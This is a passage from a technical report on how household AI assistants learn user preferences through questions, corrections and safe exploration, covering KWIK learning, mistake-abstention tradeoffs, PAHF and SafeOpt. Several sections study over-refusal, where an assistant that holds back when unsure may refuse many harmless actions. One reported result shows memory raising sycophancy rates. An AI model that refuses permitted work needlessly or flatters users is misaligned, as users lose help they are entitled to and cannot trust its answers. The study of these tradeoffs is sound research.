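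No symmetric measure of similarity could have scored above about 0.89, because training on honesty, for example, may affect loyalty more than training on loyalty affects honesty. That limit is still far above 0.45, so Tversky's objection explains only a small part of what the predictions missed. The models' internal similarities had an average correlation of 0.84 across models and training methods, so different assistants may generalise a correction in similar wrong ways. But each training run used thousands of examples, and the effects of a single user complaint might generalise differently.

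Some models also group things that people keep apart. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, used sentences that varied independently in the morality of the act described and the number of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. The correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model rated a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children −3.8 and a sentence about paying for clean water 9.3.

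The larger commercial models did not make this mistake about grammar, but in several of them morality influenced price estimates. The correlation between moral and economic ratings was 0.46 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.73 for Qwen2.5 7B, although the objects' real prices were almost unrelated to the acts described. When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral component of the open models' internal activity, the grammar and price ratings became more accurate, which suggests that this component had been interfering with them.

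They did not test learning from feedback. But if an assistant represents "expensive" and "morally good" as similar, a user's praise for a generous act could also make the assistant more likely to spend money.

A learner's disagreement with a psychological theory is weaker evidence of a problem than its disagreement with the user. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that models distinguish several kinds of moral concern but do not detectably group them as moral psychologists do, into concerns about individuals and concerns that bind groups together. A particular user may not group them that way either.

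## How many questions it takes to replace a mistake

The assistant that attributed the user's approval to the photo could have avoided bothering the landlord if it had noticed that its feedback left the matter open and asked the user. But questions take up the user's time, and an assistant that asks about everything saves no work. Learning theorists have worked out how many questions a learner needs if it may never be wrong, and how many fewer it needs for each mistake it is allowed.

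### Answering only when every explanation agrees

Li and colleagues call their framework "knows what it knows", or KWIK. In each round, the learner receives a case and either predicts the user's judgement or answers "don't know" and then sees the correct judgement. If any prediction misses the truth by more than a chosen tolerance, the whole run fails, and the chance of a failed run must stay below a chosen limit. The measure of performance is the largest number of don't-know answers the learner could give, even if an adversary picks the cases.

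In the mistake-bound model, by contrast, the learner must predict every time, and only wrong predictions are counted. A KWIK learner can always switch to this model by guessing whenever it would have said "don't know". Balsubramani notes in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) that it then makes at most as many mistakes as it would have given don't-know answers. A mistake-bound learner cannot always be converted into a KWIK learner, because it may make few mistakes yet be unable to identify which of its predictions are doubtful.

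The simplest KWIK method is enumeration. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far, predicts only when they all agree, and otherwise says "don't know". In the bar example, one of the ten regulars starts fights unless a certain other regular is there to stop him, so the owner begins with 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. On Monday, regulars 1 to 5 come. The 25 pairs in which the troublemaker is present and the peacemaker is absent imply a fight, and the other 65 imply a quiet night. The owner says "don't know", a fight breaks out, and only the 25 pairs remain.

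On Tuesday only regulars 6 to 10 come. The owner can predict a quiet night with certainty, because in all 25 pairs the troublemaker has stayed at home. The owner can do the same on Wednesday, when all ten come, because the peacemaker must be among them. If only regulars 1 and 2 come on Thursday, there would be a fight under ten of the 25 possible pairs but not under the rest, so the owner has to say "don't know" again.

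With n regulars, the owner says "I don't know" fewer than n(n − 1) times. For twenty regulars, that is at most 379 times. An owner who memorised the outcome for each group might need to say it 2²⁰ times, or over a million.

### The price of never being wrong

Suppose the user objects to exactly one of the household assistant's 1,024 kinds of action. An assistant that assumes everything is fine makes one mistake and then knows the rule. A KWIK learner has to ask about each kind of action when it first comes up, which may take 1,023 questions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, uses this class of rules, called singletons, to show how demanding KWIK is. With n attributes, the choice is between one mistake and 2ⁿ − 1 don't-know answers.

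An assistant that makes one mistake instead of asking 1,023 questions always does the one thing the user minds, so the trade is worse than the numbers alone make it seem. For example, it would learn not to forward medical letters by forwarding one.

Users with less peculiar preferences can require just as many questions. Many people accept an action only if it meets several conditions at once, such as being free and being easy to undo. This kind of rule is called a conjunction. An assistant that predicts "no" whenever it is unsure errs only when the answer turns out to be yes. If there are n attributes, the first such yes leaves at most n candidate conditions, and each later one rules out at least one more, so the assistant makes at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner may hear "no" over and over, and it can't tell from a no which condition the action failed. Li and colleagues report that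 it may have to answer "don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times. With forty attributes, the assistant that predicts "no" makes at most 41 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may need about a million questions.

Even that figure is a lower bound. If a user accepts only one kind of action, their rule is also a conjunction, with one condition for every attribute, and in the worst case the learner has to ask 2ⁿ − 1 questions.

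The number of questions depends largely on how informative the answers are. If the user gives exact scores that follow a weighted sum, a KWIK learner needs only the eleven judgements that fix the weights.

### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues propose a compromise in which the learner may make up to k mistakes. They assume it receives the right answer after every round, whether or not it made a prediction. With 1,024 hypotheses and one mistake allowed, the learner counts how many of the remaining hypotheses predict yes and how many predict no. If the smaller group has fewer than √1,024 = 32 members, the learner gives the majority's prediction. Otherwise it outputs "don't know".

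Until the learner makes its mistake, every don't-know answer removes at least 32 hypotheses, so there can be at most about 32 such answers. The mistake leaves fewer than 32 hypotheses, and ordinary enumeration then needs at most 30 more don't-know answers. Adjusting the cutoff as the list shrinks brings the total down to about √(2 × 1,024), or 45. For k mistakes and a list of |H| hypotheses, the general limit is

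(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k + 1)) don't-know answers.

The method has the same arithmetic as a well-known puzzle, in which somebody has two identical eggs and wants to find the highest of 1,024 floors from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, they would have to start at the bottom and go up a floor at a time. With two, they can drop the first egg from floor 45, then go up 44 floors, then 43, and so on. When it breaks, they use the second egg to test the floors skipped in the last jump, one by one from the lowest up. Each jump is one floor shorter than the last, so the total never exceeds 45 drops, and 45 + 44 + … + 1 = 1,035 covers the whole building. The first broken egg corresponds to the permitted mistake, after which the learner has to take the smallest possible steps.

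Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the best possible method for any list of hypotheses. They prove that mistakes and don't-know answers together never exceed the largest t for which

C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ |H|,

where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from t.

| Mistakes allowed | Don't-know answers (Sayedi and colleagues) | Mistakes and don't-know answers together (Zhang and Chaudhuri) |
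|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 1 | about 45 | 44 |
| 3 | about 23 | 12 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

With ten mistakes allowed, the learner can follow the majority every time, as in the halving algorithm. Allowing one mistake reduces the number of questions by nearly a thousand, and allowing two more reduces it by another 32. With five or more mistakes allowed, the total stays at ten.

No method can do better than the last column when the hypotheses are 1,024 possible spending limits and the user objects to any purchase above the true limit. For other kinds of rules, the best total may be lower.

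In the one-mistake version, however, the learner initially predicts only when at least 97% of the hypotheses agree, so if it makes the permitted mistake, it does so with high confidence.

### Mistakes that only withhold help

Both enumeration and the compromise must track every remaining hypothesis, and there can be exponentially many. Sayedi and colleagues also give a fast method for disjunctions, the kind of rule Winnow learns. Under such a rule, the user objects to an action if it has at least one bad attribute.

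The assistant sorts the n attributes into three lists: bad, harmless and undecided. All attributes start as undecided. If an action has an attribute from the bad list, the assistant predicts an objection. If all its attributes are on the harmless list, the assistant goes ahead. Otherwise, it predicts an objection if the action has two or more undecided attributes and says "don't know" if it has exactly one.

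Suppose the assistant is considering a present with two undecided attributes: it costs money, and other people will see it. The assistant predicts an objection and holds back. If the user says the present would have been fine, the assistant moves both attributes to the harmless list. Later, it considers a purchase that takes effect at night. Only "at night" is undecided now, so the assistant asks, and the answer determines which list that attribute goes on.

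Each mistake settles at least two attributes, and each don't-know answer settles one. With n attributes, the assistant therefore makes M ≤ n/2 mistakes and gives at most n − 2M don't-know answers. For example, if there are ten attributes and it makes two mistakes, it gives at most six don't-know answers.

Sayedi and colleagues present this method as a way to reduce the number of mistakes, but for a household the kind of mistake matters more. The assistant acts only when it knows that every attribute is harmless, so all its mistakes are false alarms. With 1,024 attributes, three of them bad, it could make 510 mistakes, while Winnow would make at most 62. However, up to 30 of Winnow's mistakes would be actions the user objects to, and an assistant using this method would never take such an action.

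An even simpler rule is to predict an objection whenever any attribute is undecided. This needs no questions and produces at most n false alarms. For this kind of user, then, asking exponentially many questions only prevents needless refusals, since harmful actions can be avoided without them. This doesn't hold for every user. If only one kind of action in 1,024 is objectionable, an assistant that holds back when in doubt may refuse 1,023 harmless kinds.

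As with Winnow, the user also has to hear about each refusal and say it was unnecessary, which takes about as much effort as answering a question.

Later work lowered the number of mistakes. A second method of Sayedi and colleagues makes at most n/3 mistakes with up to 3n/2 − 3M don't-know answers. In *Learning Disjunctions*, Demaine and Zadimoghaddam (2013) reduced the mistakes to any fixed fraction of n, while the number of don't-know answers grows only in proportion to n. They also found that if the number of mistakes grows more slowly than n/log n, the number of don't-know answers must grow faster than any power of n.

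### When no hypothesis is right, or the user slips

All these counts are based on the assumptions that the true rule is on the learner's list and that the user answers correctly. If the true rule is not on the list, enumeration is no longer guaranteed to avoid mistakes, because the remaining hypotheses may all make the same false prediction. A KWIK learner sees the right answer only after saying "don't know", so in that case it also misses the feedback that could expose the error. Li and colleagues left this as an open problem.

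In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) found that learning can become substantially slower, even on simple problems, when the best hypothesis may be somewhat wrong. The learner must also know in advance how wrong that hypothesis could be, and its own predictions may be off by slightly more than twice that amount.

Zhang and Chaudhuri consider a user whose answers depart from the best rule up to l times. The learner can't tell whether a departure is a slip or a real exception. Suppose the only rule on the list is that the user never minds, with up to two exceptions. An assistant that promises at most one mistake may have to keep asking for as long as it works, because the exceptions may not have come up yet. In general, no learner with a limited number of questions can promise fewer than l mistakes on such a list.

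A learner that may make at least l mistakes does better, but exceptions still greatly raise the limit that Zhang and Chaudhuri prove on mistakes and don't-know answers combined. With 1,024 hypotheses and three permitted mistakes, the limit rises from 12 with no exceptions to about 348 with two.

Another approach is to spot-check predictions. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that sees the right answer only when it asks, and whose rules may call for asking in some cases instead of predicting. The learner is compared with the rule that asks least often among those that never err. It drops any rule that it finds has made a mistake. If at least one remaining rule offers a prediction, the learner usually makes that prediction, but with a small probability p it asks anyway. One of the rules is "always ask", which never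 errs, so the remaining rules never all agree on a prediction and the spot checks never stop. This corrects the weakness of enumeration, because a bad rule is unlikely to survive many more than 1/p mistakes.

Over T rounds, the method can limit mistakes to about T^μ and extra questions to about T^(1−μ), where the designer chooses μ between 0 and 1. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this tradeoff in general. However, the constants can make the limit on mistakes too large to be useful. With ten rules and 10,000 requests, the balanced version spot-checks about 3% of requests, but at 95% confidence its limit on mistakes is higher than the total number of requests.

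### Mostly ordinary requests

Worst-case results assume that an adversary chooses every request, but in a household most requests are ordinary and a few are strange. Several recent papers use a model in which ordinary requests come at random from a fixed distribution and an adversary can insert any number of others. The learner never finds out which are which. Every mistake counts against it, but a don't-know answer counts only if the request was ordinary.

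It helps enormously to know what an ordinary request looks like. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, prove that a learner with this knowledge makes at most

d · ln(1 + T) / ln(4/3)

mistakes in T rounds, and on average gives at most two don't-know answers to ordinary requests. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. For a spending limit d is 1, so the limit is 32 mistakes in 10,000 requests.

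A learner without this knowledge faces a much worse trade-off. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) shows that for some rules with a VC dimension of only 1, an adversary can force any learner into either T^α/32 mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 needless don't-know answers, for any α between 0 and 1. With α = 1/2 and T = 10,000 requests, that means at least three mistakes or fifty needless questions. Blanchard and colleagues give a method that matches this trade-off up to constant factors if the adversary fixes the inserted requests in advance.

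Those results assume that the true rule is among the candidates. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) drops that assumption and allows arbitrary answers. The learner's mistakes beyond those of the best rule and its needless don't-know answers can then each grow as T^(2/3), ignoring factors that depend on the rules and on log T. For T = 10,000 requests, T^(2/3) is about 464. The guarantee covers weighted sums with a cutoff and some neural networks, and it holds even if the adversary reacts to what the learner does.

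These papers count questions in a way that suits a system that can pass strange requests to a safe default without any drawback. A household assistant, however, has to interrupt someone for each one. If 5,000 of its 10,000 requests were strange, it could ask about all of them, and under the theory none of those questions would count against it.

### When a mistake costs more than a question

The counts so far treat all mistakes as equal. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) instead assigns a penalty of 1 to a don't-know answer and K to a mistake. The same scheme underlies a proposal for scoring language models, in which a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns none and a wrong answer might lose nine, which makes K equal to 10. Jiang assumes that the learner first sees a random sample of cases with the right answers, and measures its expected penalty on the next case.

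The option to abstain improves the worst-case cost only when K exceeds 2. A learner with no idea of the answer can guess between yes and no at an average cost of K/2, which is lower than the cost of asking when K is below 2.

Above that point, the benefit depends on the user. If the user's opinions on different kinds of action are unrelated, each unseen case is, in the worst case, equally likely to be acceptable or objectionable, and abstaining reduces the cost by a factor of K/2, or 100 when K is 200. If the user instead accepts almost everything and objects to at most five of the 1,024 kinds of action, the option to abstain cuts the worst-case cost after a thousand examples by less than half. The hardest case for the learner is one where each doubtful kind of action has about a 1 in 200 chance of being objectionable, so that going ahead costs as much on average as asking.

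This result is discouraging for an assistant whose user has a few strong objections, but it concerns only average cost. Like regret, average cost can be the same for one disaster as for many small interruptions, even though a user may well prefer the interruptions.

Jiang's analysis also shows that the exponential growth in examples comes from forbidding mistakes outright. For conjunctions that only require attributes to be present, with twenty attributes and K at 200, the learner needs about 523/ε examples to bring its expected cost down to ε, ignoring constant factors. If mistakes are forbidden, the 523 becomes at least 184,756, and it grows exponentially with the number of attributes. A designer can avoid this growth by assigning mistakes a finite penalty, however large, but it may be impossible to assign one to irreparable harm.

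## Questions before acting and corrections afterwards

The question counts above are based on the assumption that a learner can tell when it doesn't know something, which a confidently wrong assistant can't do. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with drinks in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*. The assistant has learned that the user's favourite drink is Coke. When the user is sleepy and asks for a drink, wanting tea, the assistant finds Coke in its notes, sees no reason to ask and brings Coke. Later the user goes off Coke and starts to prefer Sprite. The notes still list Coke, so the assistant again sees no reason to ask and brings the wrong drink.

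The tea is a context-dependent preference. The user's tastes haven't changed, but the note left out a condition. The switch to Sprite is preference drift, and the note was correct until then. A question would have prevented either mistake, but the assistant asks only when it is uncertain, and it wasn't in either case. The user's complaint is often the first sign of the error.

Liang and colleagues therefore combine questions with corrections in a system called PAHF, short for Personalized Agents from Human Feedback. For each request, it goes through five steps:

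1. It searches its notes on this user for any that are relevant to the request.
2. If the notes leave the request ambiguous, it asks the user a question.
3. It acts.
4. If the action was wrong, the user corrects it.
5. A language model checks whether the user's reply contains personal information and, if so, condenses it into a short note. If a similar note already exists, the model merges the two. Otherwise it adds a new one.

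Answers to questions go into the notes in the same way as corrections.

### What each kind of feedback can guarantee

Liang and colleagues prove one result about corrections and one about questions. Both count wrong actions, and every mistake counts equally.

Suppose no request looks ambiguous, so the assistant never asks questions, and the user's preferences change at most K times in T rounds. An assistant that updates its notes after the first mistake following each change makes at most K mistakes, but if it ignores corrections, its mistakes can grow in proportion to T. The proof uses the example of a user who switches from one drink to another at a random moment. Without feedback, the assistant's behaviour can't depend on when the switch happens, so on average it gets at least a quarter of the rounds wrong, or 75 out of 300, compared with one mistake if it uses corrections.

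Corrections are indispensable here only if the assistant never rechecks the user's preference. An assistant that knew the user might switch at any moment would have good reason to doubt its notes halfway through. If it asked "Is it still Coke?" every 20 rounds, it would ask 15 questions in 300 rounds and bring at most 19 wrong drinks per change.

The result about questions assumes that preferences stay the same but that a share γ of the rounds is ambiguous. An assistant that never asks has at least a fixed chance of error in each ambiguous round, so its mistakes grow in proportion to γT. If the assistant instead asks k questions in each of these rounds, each with m possible answers, and every answer divides the probability of a wrong action by at least m, that probability falls to at most m^(−k).

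Together, the two results limit the expected number of mistakes, E[R_T], to

E[R_T] = O(K + γT·m^(−k)),

where O means "up to a constant factor". R_T is the regret compared with an assistant that always knows the user's current preferences and so makes no mistakes. For 300 rounds with three changes of preference, 60 ambiguous requests and four possible answers per question, the expression in brackets is 63 without questions, 18 with one question per ambiguous request and about 7 with two. Liang and colleagues point out that if k grows with the logarithm of T, the second term all but disappears. Here that would take five questions per ambiguous request, or 300 in total. The bound does not count the user's effort in answering them.

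The proof also assumes that a correction reveals the right action, and that the assistant then gets every later unambiguous request right until the next change. "Bring me tea instead" reveals the right drink for the moment, but not whether the user wants tea when sleepy, every evening, or always from now on. *AdaMem* (2026) tests agents in two modes. In one, the user gives the right answer and states the preference behind it, and in the other, the agent has to infer the preference from the answer.

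If the assistant replaces "Coke" with "tea" in its notes, it will bring tea to a wide-awake user the next morning. After another correction, it will write "Coke" again. The user's preferences don't change, but the assistant makes a mistake whenever the user goes from alert to sleepy or back.

### Simulated users who change their minds

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF on 40 simulated users with household tasks and 20 with online shopping. Each household user made 30 requests per phase and followed rules such as "coffee in general, but herbal tea when drowsy". Each shopping user made 45 requests per phase, and for each one the agent had to choose one of three products or buy nothing. A product was acceptable only if all its listed features suited the user, and many of the wrong products had only one unacceptable feature.

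In the first phase, the agent learned about each user from feedback, going through the same requests several times. In the second, it handled new requests without feedback. In the third, the researchers gave every user a new persona and repeated the original requests, so that the old notes led to wrong answers. For example, a household user who had wanted herbal tea when drowsy might now want an energy drink. The fourth phase tested the agent on the new preferences, again without feedback. The agent could ask at most one question per task.

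| Success rate in the test phases | Household, original preferences | Household, new preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, new preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

The paper's text gives 67.9% and 70.5% as household results for the new preferences, but its tables and the project page list them under the original preferences, as this report does.

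After the household users changed, the agent that could only ask questions did worse than an agent with no memory. Its notes looked complete, so it rarely asked. These results are for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the newer GPT-4.1 did no better in the same position (35.1%). The effect was weaker in shopping, where the questions-only agent scored higher after the change than before it, but still 14 points below the agent with both kinds of feedback.

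Adding questions to corrections raised these scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 points. But the scores come from the phases without feedback, so they measure what the agent had learned, not its mistakes while learning. Questions helped most by reducing those early mistakes. On the first pass through the requests, agents that could ask were right substantially more often than the agent that had only corrections, which had to make a mistake before it could learn anything.

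Language models simulated the users, except that a fixed rule judged the purchases and named the unacceptable feature. The simulated users were unusually clear. One told the agent, "I changed my previous preference for herbal tea, but now I prefer coffee". A real user might say only "not that one", or accept the tea without comment.

### Deciding what a correction means

A correction can also mislead the assistant. *CAPTURE* (2026) describes an agent that has noted a user's preference for detailed technical explanations and then receives a message that contradicts it. The user's preference may have changed, or the user may be sarcastic about a long answer. An agent that accepts every contradiction is easy to manipulate, and one that rejects them all stops adapting. Under the proposed method, the agent asks the user when its belief about the right response is close to evenly divided. The method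 still relies on the agent's doubt, but here the contradiction creates doubt that the agent lacked before its first mistake.

An assistant can record an instruction accurately but give it the wrong scope. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), one user asks an assistant to work on a single task at a time during a personal session, and the assistant records this as a general rule. When the user corrects it in a work session, it records the correction only as an exception for closely related sub-tasks. In the paper's tests, notes kept in files helped assistants follow changes over time but did not help them tell two contexts apart.

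Stored preferences can also affect tasks where they aren't relevant. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), agents failed tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) 19.3% of the time without memory and roughly 37.5% to 44.9% with it.

An old note can still influence an agent after a new one is added. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes a user who asks for material on Indian classical music theory. The agent recognises the new interest and finds suitable material, but still links it to the user's old interest in Pacific Island music. Deleting outdated notes may therefore help. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) includes a user whose tastes in food changed over time. For this user, an agent that kept a running summary and crossed out old preferences did better than one that searched through individual records.

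### When a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve the outcome by more than the question costs the user. On the earlier scale, an errand done well is worth 1 point and a wrongly forwarded medical letter costs 200. Suppose that answering a question costs half a point. If the assistant thinks there is a probability p that the user would object to its forwarding the letter, it expects

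(1 − p) − 200p points if it forwards the letter now,

(1 − p) − 0.5 points if it asks first, and

0 points if it does nothing.

Asking is the best option when p is between 0.25% and 50%. For a wrong carton of milk, the 200 becomes 1, and asking is never better than both alternatives. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people reason in a similar way, and that their uncertainty therefore matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

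Like the questions-only agent, this rule fails when the assistant is confident but wrong. If the assistant is wrongly 99.9% sure that the user wants the letter forwarded, it expects a question to save only 0.2 points, so it forwards the letter and the user loses 200 points.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to language models. The paper's method, REVOIR, has a model list several things the user might mean and weigh how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve the result.

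The tests of REVOIR used simulated cooking tasks in which users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Without examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, almost the same as an agent that always asked, with one-eleventh as many questions. With examples, it satisfied 56% to 59%. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

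Sometimes it is better to act and let the user object. In a separate test on ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR with a small open model asked 5.6 questions per conversation to get its best result when its first answer was final. When the simulated user could correct the answer, it gave slightly better answers with two to four questions and corrections in total. Acting first makes sense when a wrong answer wastes a few seconds of the user's reading time, but not when a mistake lets the user's brother read a medical letter, because a correction cannot undo that.

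REVOIR's estimate of the chance that the user will correct it also depends on its own confidence. The estimate is one minus the weight of its highest-weighted interpretation, so it falls as REVOIR becomes more certain. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary language models generally asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased, apparently because they spent the extra effort composing an answer.

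The burden of answering a question also varies from person to person. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) explores training assistants to ask for no more effort than users choose to give.

### Which question to ask, and in what form

An assistant can also reduce the burden by getting more information from each answer. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train Your Agent*, tried this on a version of the island grid, where a robot must reach a goal without stepping into the water. Before moving, the robot asks which of two possible moves the user prefers. The user also gives a simple justification, saying either that both moves are safe or that at least one is deadly. After a warning, the robot asks about other moves it could have made, so it learns where the danger is without entering it. Kazantzidis and colleagues call the full method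 JPAL-HA.

Anand and Saisubramanian's robot rejects the move the user didn't pick, but this robot has no reason to, because the user can say that both moves are safe.

| Method | Deaths per 100 training runs | Questions before acting, per run |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 7 | 26.3 |
| With justifications | 4 | 31.1 |
| With justifications and hypothetical moves (JPAL-HA) | 2 | 25.9 |
| JPAL-HA, asking less readily | 13 | 24.0 |

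The first three rows are averages over 1,000 simulated runs. By comparison, a standard trial-and-error learner died at least 20 times in a single run. The full method avoided more deaths than plain preferences did, with about the same number of questions.

In the last row, asking less readily saved about two questions per run but caused 11 more deaths per 100 runs, or one extra death for every 17 questions saved. Kazantzidis and colleagues put the time per question at 5.9 seconds, based on the fastest of eight volunteers who trained the robot on a computer. The average volunteer took about 8.3 seconds, so answering those 17 questions would have taken less than two and a half minutes.

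The more often the robot has asked from a square, the less likely it is to ask there again. In the cautious setting, the probability of asking is 0.95 raised to the number of questions already asked there, so it falls below one half after 14 questions. This works because the water doesn't move. If a user's preferences changed, the robot would be least likely to ask in the situations it had asked about most often.

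Anand and Saisubramanian let the robot choose the form of its questions as well as the situations it asks about. It can ask the user to approve an action, compare two actions, correct an action or demonstrate a safe one. In their earlier simulations, Anand and Saisubramanian found that corrections taught the robot with the least feedback but needed constant supervision. The robot therefore gives each form a score,

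ψ / (V × C) + √(log t / n),

and uses the form with the highest one. Here ψ is the probability that the user will respond, C is the effort required, and V measures how far the robot's predictions still differ from the feedback it has received in that form. The second term favours forms that the robot has received only n times in t rounds of learning, if n is small.

In a study published in February 2026, 30 people taught a real robot arm to deliver a toy and a box without hitting obstacles such as a glass vase. Each person tried four ways of choosing questions. A mild collision counted as 5 penalty points and a severe one as 10.

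| How the robot chose its questions | Average penalty | Workload, from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive situations and forms | 3.83 | 2.34 |
| Earlier method that adapts to the user's reliability | 5.00 | 2.64 |
| Adaptive situations, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 |
| Random situations, adaptive forms | 11.55 | 2.26 |

Choosing both the situation and the form was clearly better than choosing only one. The advantage over the earlier method is less certain, because the difference of 1.17 points is smaller than the standard error of the adaptive method's average (1.21). The only statistically significant difference in workload was between random situations and the earlier method, so the study does not show that the fully adaptive method is easier on users. When participants rated the forms separately, they rated approving an action as significantly less work than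 demonstrating one (2.11 against 2.62).

The method also assumes the robot knows how likely the user is to answer each kind of question. In the study, participants rated this themselves after practising each kind. A household assistant would also have to ask users for these ratings, or learn by trial and error and sometimes interrupt people at the wrong moment.

### Several tasks waiting for one person

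One person may have several assistants working at once, each with its own questions. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, separate the cost of interrupting the person, the cost of answering and the cost of leaving a task unfinished. They find that an agent with other work to do can do better by asking earlier, because it can keep working while it waits. They also show that ranking questions by considering each task in isolation is not always optimal, because answering one question delays the others. In 864 simulated cases, their method, which estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules.

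An agent can also search old records for the answer before interrupting anyone. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 40% chance of success. After one, two and three failures, the next search's chance falls to 33%, 25% and 17%, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there. At some point, asking someone becomes better than searching again.

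Wang and colleagues assume that any answer the agent finds is correct. This assumption is reasonable for a technical specification but less so for a person's tastes. A household assistant that looks through last year's shopping orders to avoid bothering the user may find that the user bought Coke and have no reason to ask whether they still drink it.

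## Exploring outward from actions known to be safe

Asking questions doesn't help if the assistant sees no reason to ask, and a correction can't undo forwarding a medical letter. A stricter design starts the assistant with one or more known-safe actions, which somebody has established as acceptable before learning starts and to which the assistant can always return. The assistant tries another action only when even a pessimistic estimate of the user's score for it is acceptable. Each trial improves the estimates for similar actions, so the set of permitted actions can grow.

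### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt. The designer supplies the known-safe actions, a threshold h below which no action's score may fall, a measure d of the distance between any two actions, and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the score can change per unit of distance.

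SafeOpt keeps a confidence interval for every action, which is the range that probably contains the user's true score. It calculates the interval with a Gaussian process, the same kind of model that generalised from the candy theft. If action a is already in the safe set and the lower end of its interval is l(a), SafeOpt adds action b when

l(a) − L · d(a, b) ≥ h.

This worst-case calculation assumes that the score of a is as low as the feedback allows, and that the score drops as steeply as L allows from a to b.

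Suppose the user has a large family with many birthdays. The assistant can remind the user, send a greeting to the relative, order a present to the user's house, or have a present delivered to the relative. These are the four combinations of two attributes, "costs money" and "others see it". The threshold is 0, the distance between two actions is the number of attributes on which they differ, and L is 2 points per attribute. Only the reminder is known to be safe. To keep the arithmetic short, each trial here narrows only the interval of the action tried. In SafeOpt, it also narrows the intervals of similar actions.

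| What the assistant tries | Interval for that action | Lower end minus 2 | Safe set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reminder | 1.2 to 4.8 | −0.8 | Reminder |
| More reminders | 2.4 to 3.6 | 0.4 | Reminder, greeting, order to the house |
| Several greetings | 0.8 to 1.8 | −1.2 | The same three |
| Several orders to the house | 2.4 to 3.6 | 0.4 | All four |

One reminder does not provide enough evidence to try anything new. After more reminders, the greeting and the order to the house qualify as safe to try, because each differs from a reminder in one attribute. Delivery to the relative differs in two attributes, and 2.4 − 4 = −1.6 is below the threshold, so it qualifies only after the orders to the house have gone well.

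SafeOpt chooses its trials from two groups of safe actions. Expanders might add a new action to the safe set if their score were high, and maximisers might still be the best action. It tries the action in either group with the widest interval. After several greetings, the upper end of the greeting's interval is 1.8. SafeOpt then stops sending greetings, because 1.8 is too low to add a neighbouring action to the safe set and is also below 2.4, the lower end of the reminder's interval, so a greeting cannot be the best action.

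If the assumptions hold, then with a probability the designer chooses, SafeOpt never takes an action below the threshold and eventually gets within ε of the best action it can safely reach. Sui and colleagues tested it by having it recommend films, with the average rating as the threshold. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* five stars, SafeOpt's first four recommendations were all above the threshold, while an algorithm without safety limits fell below it with its fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*. The test may have been easier than real use, because the algorithms could recommend only films that the user had already rated, and people probably avoid many films they expect to hate.

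### Good actions out of reach

The safe set can stop growing before it includes the best action. Suppose the user dislikes parcels at home and scores orders to the house at 1.6 instead of about 3, but would score delivery to the relative at 3.2. However many orders to the house the assistant places, the lower end of the interval for their score cannot correctly rise above 1.6. Since 1.6 − 2 is below the threshold, the assistant can't certify the delivery from those orders, and it can't do so from the greeting or the reminder either. It will go on sending reminders, although the best action is only two attributes away.

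Sui and colleagues compare SafeOpt only with the best reachable action, because no safe learner with the same information could do better. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) instead permits actions whose *optimistic* estimate is acceptable, which lets the learner search separate safe regions but leads to some violations. Its rationale is that in many applications a fair share of actions would be safe even if chosen at random. That may be true of presents, but it is a poor reason to forward a letter. An assistant with a user nearby can more simply ask whether presents may go straight to relatives. If the user says yes, the assistant has a second known-safe action on the far side of the gap.

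SafeOpt can also waste trials. Actions at the edge of the safe set reveal the most about actions outside it, so the user may have to put up with a series of barely acceptable actions, even when the assistant has no use for the ones outside. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) proposed goal-oriented safe exploration (GoOSE), which investigates an action's safety only when the task calls for it.

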